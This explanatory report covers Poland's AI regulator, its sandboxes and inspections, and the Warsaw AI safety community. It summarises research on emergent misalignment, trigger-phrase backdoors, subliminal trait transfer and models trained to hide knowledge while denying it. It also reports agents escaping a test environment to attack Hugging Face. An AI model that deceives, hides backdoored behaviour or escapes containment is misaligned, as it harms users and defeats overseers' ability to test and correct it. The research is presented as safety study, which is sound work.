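A company that wants to use a sandbox has to win a competition. The AI Commission publishes the criteria and the deadline, and the company sends in a project plan with a test timetable, goals, risk procedures and rules for personal data. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026), the ministry also expects applicants to give a technical description of the system and explain how widely they plan to use it.

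A panel scores the applications and admits those with the highest scores until the projects reach a limit on the number of people they may affect. Companies without a base in the EU have the lowest priority. Rejected applicants have seven days to appeal, and a different panel reconsiders their applications.

Tests last six to 12 months. They are free for small and medium-sized companies, while larger ones pay at most four times the monthly minimum wage. During the test, the AI Commission can help a company comply with the AI Act or exempt it from certain duties, mostly those concerning records, technical documentation and certification. The exemptions do not cover the bans or human oversight of high-risk systems. The company must tell users that they are part of a test.

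Standerski said a sandbox would take three months to launch. The ministry had considered a pilot with only some of the services for the first six months, but dropped the idea because companies would not have had full support.

Paula Skrzypecka, a lawyer who specialises in new technologies, told Rzeczpospolita that she had never come across a project that a sandbox had really sped up. She accepts that a sandbox can help a company building a system for the public sector, because the company gets to know the officials and their procedures. She thinks real customers are a better test for an ordinary business product.

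Her doubt is reasonable, because the act offers a cheaper way to settle a legal question. For 150 złoty, any company can ask the AI Commission how the rules apply to its case. The commission must answer within 30 days, or 60 in complicated cases, and its answer binds the regulator. If it misses the deadline, the company's own interpretation stands. A company leaving the sandbox can get a similar opinion free within 14 days, but only after at least six months of testing.

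The exemptions also help companies little for now, because most of them concern high-risk duties that the EU has postponed. The ministry's case therefore depends mainly on technical help. Small companies often lack specialists and a safe place to test, and the act lets the AI Commission provide the equipment. If the sandbox offers only legal advice, few companies will have a good reason to wait for a competition.

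### Choosing the first chair

In September 2026, twenty-two civil society groups asked the speakers of both houses of parliament to publish the list of candidates for chair of the regulator (KRiBSI) and hold a public hearing. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026) argued that the first chair would strongly influence how Poland applied the new rules.

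They got their hearing, but on 11 September, three days before nominations closed, the only candidate was Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the ministry's GovTech department (Łozińska, 2026, *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*). Krzypkowska studied mathematics and information science at the Warsaw University of Technology and philosophy at the University of Warsaw, and once worked for Microsoft. At the ministry she had been responsible for PLLuM and for two planned AI computing centres, in Poznań and Kraków. She also co-wrote the government's policy for AI development and had the job of carrying it out.

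At the Senate hearing on 15 September, she spoke for nearly an hour and a half and described a regulator that would enforce the rules but also explain them and help companies apply them. Civil society groups questioned her about the new body's independence, support for business and the safety of users, including during elections, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026).

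Three days later the Sejm appointed her by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, as Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reported. She had much less support than the act had received in June. The Senate still had to consent, but by the end of the month she was giving interviews as chair.

Under the act, she may not belong to a political party, and parliament can dismiss her only for listed reasons, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a conflict of interest. The director of the IDEAS Research Institute has no such protection from the ministers who supervise him.

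The weak point is the support around the chair, which comes from the digital ministry. The AI Commission has no staff of its own, so ministry employees carry out its inspections, though the act requires them to be independent when they do so. Its money comes from the ministry's part of the budget, and it shares the ministry's address, Królewska 27.

This matters most when the ministry's own products are involved. If someone complained about the PLLuM assistant in the mObywatel app, ministry employees would be inspecting a ministry service, and the chair would be judging a model she used to be responsible for. The act's rule on excluding members from meetings covers cases in which the member is a party, which Krzypkowska would not be. She could still choose to stand aside, and probably should.

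### The first inspections

Krzypkowska announced that her first inspection plan would cover emotion recognition at work, "undressing" apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and tools that create images of child sexual abuse. She later added the labelling of deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings of real people). These priorities fit her view that the harm AI can do today deserves more attention than hypothetical future systems. They are also practical because the relevant bans and labelling duties already apply.

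The AI Commission normally inspects companies remotely, after giving at least seven days' notice. This works for checking an employer's documents, but the maker of an "undressing" app could use the week to delete evidence or disappear. The Commission can visit in person without notice if it has good reason to suspect harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, and it will probably need to do so for these apps. If it finds a problem in an ordinary inspection, it usually gives the company at least 30 days to correct it before considering whether to open proceedings.

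According to the headline of Rzeczpospolita's 30 September interview, *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), the first complaints were already coming in. The rules on handling them took effect four weeks later.

By early November, the regulator, KRiBSI, had used its website to announce its first meeting, online services for complaints and individual opinions, and a call for candidates for its advisory council. Standerski had expected the AI Commission to start work in November, so it was on time or slightly early. In late November, Rzeczpospolita's *Przed kontrolą KRiBSI. Jak uporządkować używanie AI w firmie* (2026) was still advising companies on how to prepare for an inspection, starting with a list of the AI they use. Some may have acquired AI without noticing, through an update to old software.

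In December, Krzypkowska told a conference in Warsaw that most Polish companies did not understand the AI rules and that this was, in a sense, not their fault. Nauka w Polsce's *Szefowa Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026) quoted her as saying that the regulator's role was to guide them as simply as possible. Guidance is a sensible start for a body a few weeks old, but it will not stop companies that knowingly sell banned tools.

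### Deepfakes and NASK's part in the system

The AI Commission's powers against deepfakes are indirect. It supervises AI systems and the companies behind them, so it can order the maker of an "undressing" app to withdraw it, or fine a company that fails to label a synthetic video. The act contains no procedure for removing a video from a social network, and it does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. If a pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate, the regulator can pursue the app's maker, but the pupil's conduct falls under other laws.

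Other bodies therefore have to do part of the work. The AI Commission cooperates with the coordinator for the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and with the broadcasting council on AI-generated pictures, sound and video in the media. It also exchanges information with CSIRT NASK, one of three national teams that respond to cybersecurity incidents. For example, a fake video that lures people to a fraudulent investment site could concern both the Commission and a cybersecurity team.

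NASK could also help with inspections. The AI Commission may ask institutes under the digital minister for experts to assess how a system behaves and whether it meets the AI Act's requirements. NASK is an obvious choice because it has an AI safety research centre. The act sets the payment at 1.5 percent of an average monthly wage per case, or about two and a half hours' pay, so NASK would have to cover almost the whole cost of a serious technical analysis itself.

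Krzypkowska told a Sejm committee that she saw the main threats in cybersecurity and AI-generated disinformation, and that the AI Commission should quickly tell the public which reports of AI incidents were true and which were false or exaggerated. To do this well, the commission will need technical evidence as quickly as the rumours spread. It has a small budget and borrowed staff, so it will probably depend on NASK for much of that evidence.

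## AI safety research and community groups in Warsaw

A small group of people in Warsaw is concerned with AI safety, by which they mean preventing serious harm from advanced systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. The AI Commission, by contrast, deals with systems that companies already sell or use. AI Safety Poland, the national community, argues on its website that systems far more capable than people may arrive soon, that their goals may conflict with ours, and that human extinction could result. It wants Polish decision-makers to take the risk seriously, and it also wants more foreign contacts, research money and people doing technical work.

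### From effective altruism to AI Safety Poland

The community grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Its Polish foundation, EA Poland, dates from 2018. In a report on its work, EA Poland (2023) described a revival in which organisers had restarted the Warsaw group, registered a student group with six coordinators at the University of Warsaw, and helped to start two online groups on AI safety, one technical and one about governance. EA Poland also admitted that the community had tended to go dormant whenever its main organisers left.

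Funding soon became the more urgent problem. After an unexpected funding cut, EA Poland appealed for $19,000 to complete its 2024 budget. The group recalled that it entered the year knowing individual donors would be its only support from February (EA Poland, 2024).

Both Warsaw groups survived. According to Szulc's *State of EA Poland in 2025, Goals for 2026, and Funding Opportunity* (2025), between 10 and 15 people were meeting in the city every month in late 2025. The student group, Effective Altruism UW, holds social evenings and occasional talks. In April 2025 it invited the researcher Jan Betley to introduce AI safety at the mathematics faculty (Crossweb, *AI Safety*, 2025).

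AI Safety Poland began in 2025, when Marcel Windys and Jakub Nowak, two members of the EA community, opened an online chat workspace. Jakub Kryś, a London-based researcher at the non-profit SaferAI, joined them and began advising people on careers. Patryk Wielopolski, who has a doctorate in AI, brought contacts at Polish universities. EA Poland became the fiscal sponsor, so AI Safety Poland was formally one of its projects. Chris Szulc, EA Poland's director, doubted that his organisation would spend more than two to four hours a week on it in 2026.

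The online talks started on 23 October 2025 with an introduction by Kryś. The event pages show 43 people for that first talk and 63 for one in December, but Szulc gives an average of 25 for four talks, so the pages probably count sign-ups. Five more talks followed in the first quarter of 2026, and the organisers revived a reading club, which had met twice by spring. Meetings in Warsaw have been small since the EA conference of 2023:

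| Date | Event in Warsaw | People |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | EAGxWarsaw, an effective altruism conference | 250, about 100 of them from the Polish community |
| October 2025 | Panel on AI safety at the University of Warsaw | 30 |
| Autumn 2025 | Social event after the ML in PL conference | About 40 |
| 4 February 2026 | Meetup with NASK | More than 35 |
| 26 March 2026 | Social meetup at short notice | 13 signed up |

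The NASK meetup could have been much larger, but the room was too small for the more than 90 people who had expressed interest. AI Safety Poland's events drew about 85 people in Kraków and 160 in Wrocław the following month (AI Safety Poland, 2026). By then the group had 545 subscribers to its events calendar and 120 people using its chat workspace each month, up from 85 in January.

It does this with very little money. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, gave it $4,800, mainly for the local costs of five events. Organisers or partners pay for the rest. In spring 2026 the team described itself as unpaid volunteers, although Nowak had agreed to work half-time as executive director until the end of September. Funding would partly determine whether he could continue, perhaps full-time.

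The most ambitious plan was a full day of talks and networking on 24 October 2026. AI Safety Poland's *Warsaw AI Safety Day 2026* (2026) forecast almost 250 attendees, about seven times as many as came to the NASK meetup. The organisers published this forecast before opening registration or announcing a venue or speakers, so it is weak evidence of actual attendance. The announcement lists the student group as a co-organiser, which shows that the group was still active. It also names a foundation called AI Safety Poland, which suggests that the community had set up its own legal entity, as planned.

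### From a first meeting to research

Newcomers can follow a path similar to Wielopolski's. He was reading about AI safety on his own when he found the community's website and signed up for a career consultation with Kryś, who helped him see what he knew and what he was missing. He then attended ML4Good, an intensive training course, and helped organise AI Safety Poland's events. He now works as a research manager at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

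Kryś and his colleagues held only 15 AI safety consultations in 2025. Most people drop out earlier, after becoming curious but before attending a second meeting. Piotr Zaborszczyk, a programmer who had studied at the University of Warsaw, won a small grant to recruit its students. In *Reach the university that trained close to 20% of OpenAI early employees*, on the funding site Manifund, he says that 15 hours of meetups in Warsaw produced no recruits. He also helped organise the October 2025 panel, and only one of its 30 attendees became an active member of his online groups.

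Zaborszczyk then wrote to more than 20,000 people on Facebook, and 160 joined a discussion group, most of whom only read what others wrote. These are one organiser's results, and AI Safety Poland's events have attracted more people. But the results suggest that attendance is a poor measure of how many people will ever do research.

People who do continue often have to leave, at least for a while. AI Safety Poland plans to find talented people, convince them that the risk is high and neglected, and help them train, mostly through existing international programmes. Tomek Korbak, who gave the December talk, studied at the University of Warsaw and went on to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI. A community can count a career like his as a success for AI safety even though Warsaw loses a researcher. To offer more at home, AI Safety Poland hopes to help one or two Polish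 universities create elective courses.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known safety study with a Warsaw author is *Emergent Misalignment*, which describes a side effect of fine-tuning. Betley, Tan and colleagues released it in February 2025, and *Nature* published an expanded version in January 2026. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a lecturer and scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology, is the only one of the eight original authors with a post at a Warsaw institution. Jan Betley, the first author, works for Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, California.

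The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers had removed comments and variable names that gave the flaw away. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to grade the answers.

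On eight such questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, for example, or suggested that a bored user try a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The team trained other copies to find out what had caused the change:

| Training examples | Explanation under test | Misaligned answers |
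|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, flaw not mentioned | (main experiment) | About 20% |
| Secure code | Any training on code does this | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Insecure code does this whatever the reason for it | Almost none |
| Compliance with harmful requests | The model has simply lost its habit of refusing | Far fewer than in the main experiment |

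The security class is the most revealing comparison because the assistant's code was the same as in the main experiment, and the only difference was that the user had a good reason to want it. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

In a further experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the trigger was present, and almost never without it. A developer who tested this model without knowing the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

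The 20 percent rate is for eight questions that the researchers selected, but on a larger set that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The models were answering questions in a chat, so the study does not show that they would pursue harmful plans over days or weeks.

Later work has made the result easier to explain. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and dangerous sports advice, so code is not essential. Misalignment rates reached 40 percent, and even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect.

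In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the models that was also strong when a model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model misaligned, and weakening it made the model behave better. On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and examples of quietly harmful help make it more likely to act like a villain. The team could repair the model with a few hundred good examples, so a developer who notices the problem may be able to fix it.

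### Other research in Warsaw

Sztyber-Betley also co-wrote *Subliminal Learning* (2025) with Cloud, Le and other colleagues abroad. They instructed one model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on those numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 percent of answers, up from 12 percent. A misaligned model could similarly pass on its bad behaviour, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. This matters because developers often train models on text from other models, and they may not be able to tell from reading it which traits it will pass on.

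Bartosz Cywiński, a doctoral student at the Warsaw University of Technology, works on getting models to reveal what they conceal. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), he and colleagues abroad trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model answered as though the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. In one of the most effective methods for uncovering the secrets, the researchers wrote the first words of a confession and let the model continue. Secrets that a model acquired during ordinary training could be harder to find than these, which the researchers had planted themselves.

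Przemysław Biecek's group studies explainability, the methods that show why a model produced a particular result. Its DALEX software, for example, shows which inputs most influenced a prediction. Biecek and Wojciech Samek argued in *Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) that explanations should help experts find a model's faults, but that too many only reassure users. In October 2025 the Warsaw University of Technology opened the Centre for Credible AI, which Biecek leads.

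Some people doubt that this kind of work belongs in AI safety. Zaborszczyk complains that AI Safety Poland concentrates on subjects such as explainability and is too afraid to discuss threats to humanity's existence. The charge of fear seems inconsistent with the community's website and with its first talk, which covered the risk that superintelligent AI could pose to humanity. Whether the group should concentrate on explainability is partly a matter of taste, but the OpenAI study of misaligned models depended on looking inside them, which is close to what explainability researchers do.

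NASK has the largest official role. According to the OECD, it announced its AI safety centre in December 2024 and formed it from its existing AI division. The centre covers much more than advanced AI. NASK's *AI Safety Research Center* describes work on subjects from biometrics to machine learning that is explainable by design. Two strands of work are closer to the community's concerns. In March, NASK's *Safe AI* (2026) announced a project, led by Sebastian Cygert, to evaluate large models and make them safer and more transparent. Maciej Chrabąszcz looks for cases where a model behaves badly or strangely and tries to explain them, according to NASK's *Maciej Chrabąszcz*.

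On 23 October 2026 NASK and OpenAI signed an agreement on testing advanced systems, finding their weaknesses and improving safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute*, notes that NASK serves as Poland's AI safety institute. The commitment is loose, since OpenAI describes it as an agreement "to explore collaboration". Under an earlier arrangement, CERT Polska, the NASK team that responds to cyberattacks, received access to OpenAI's security models in July and used them to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik has since fixed all six.

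Outside researchers need this kind of access, because they cannot study an unreleased model without its developer's permission. But it could make NASK less willing to criticise OpenAI. That would be awkward if the AI Commission asked NASK's experts to assess a product built on an OpenAI model.

### Are AI agents taking control?

Krzypkowska, the AI Commission's chair, is sceptical of some of the community's language. In Rzeczpospolita's *Pamela Krzypkowska, przewodnicząca Komisji ds. AI* (2026), the interviewer asked her whether people should fear autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. She replied that talk of agents taking control was clearly anthropomorphism, because people write today's agents. She said that someone had chosen the architecture of the "black box" and trained it, and she saw no reason to shift responsibility from that person to the software.

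She also concentrated on the present because a system that people may one day regard as primitive can already help decide who gets a job. She pointed out that fear attracts attention, and that a company flatters its own product when it says a model is so powerful it must be stopped. She accepted that AI carries real risks and did not accuse everyone who gives such warnings of exploiting fear.

Her point about responsibility is strong, because a company that could blame its agent would have less reason to test it properly. Safety researchers can accept this and still object to the claim that people write agents. Programmers write the software that connects a model to tools and gives it tasks, but the model's behaviour comes largely from training, and nobody has to specify it line by line. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a model praised the enslavement of humans after training on 6,000 examples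 that contained only code. The researchers were responsible for that training, but no programmer wrote an instruction to produce the behaviour.

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its test agents had escaped a controlled environment and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI and Poland’s NASK collaborate on AI safety research* (2026) adds that Anthropic has also reported undesired behaviour by its agents. OpenAI's disclosure led to a lawsuit against the company in San Francisco.

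The lawsuit supports Krzypkowska's view that people must answer for what their systems do, and the attack supports the researchers' view that those people may not know in advance how their systems will behave. When inspecting a system, regulators can use documents to find out who built it and what they intended, but they need tests, including tests in unusual conditions, to find out how it behaves.
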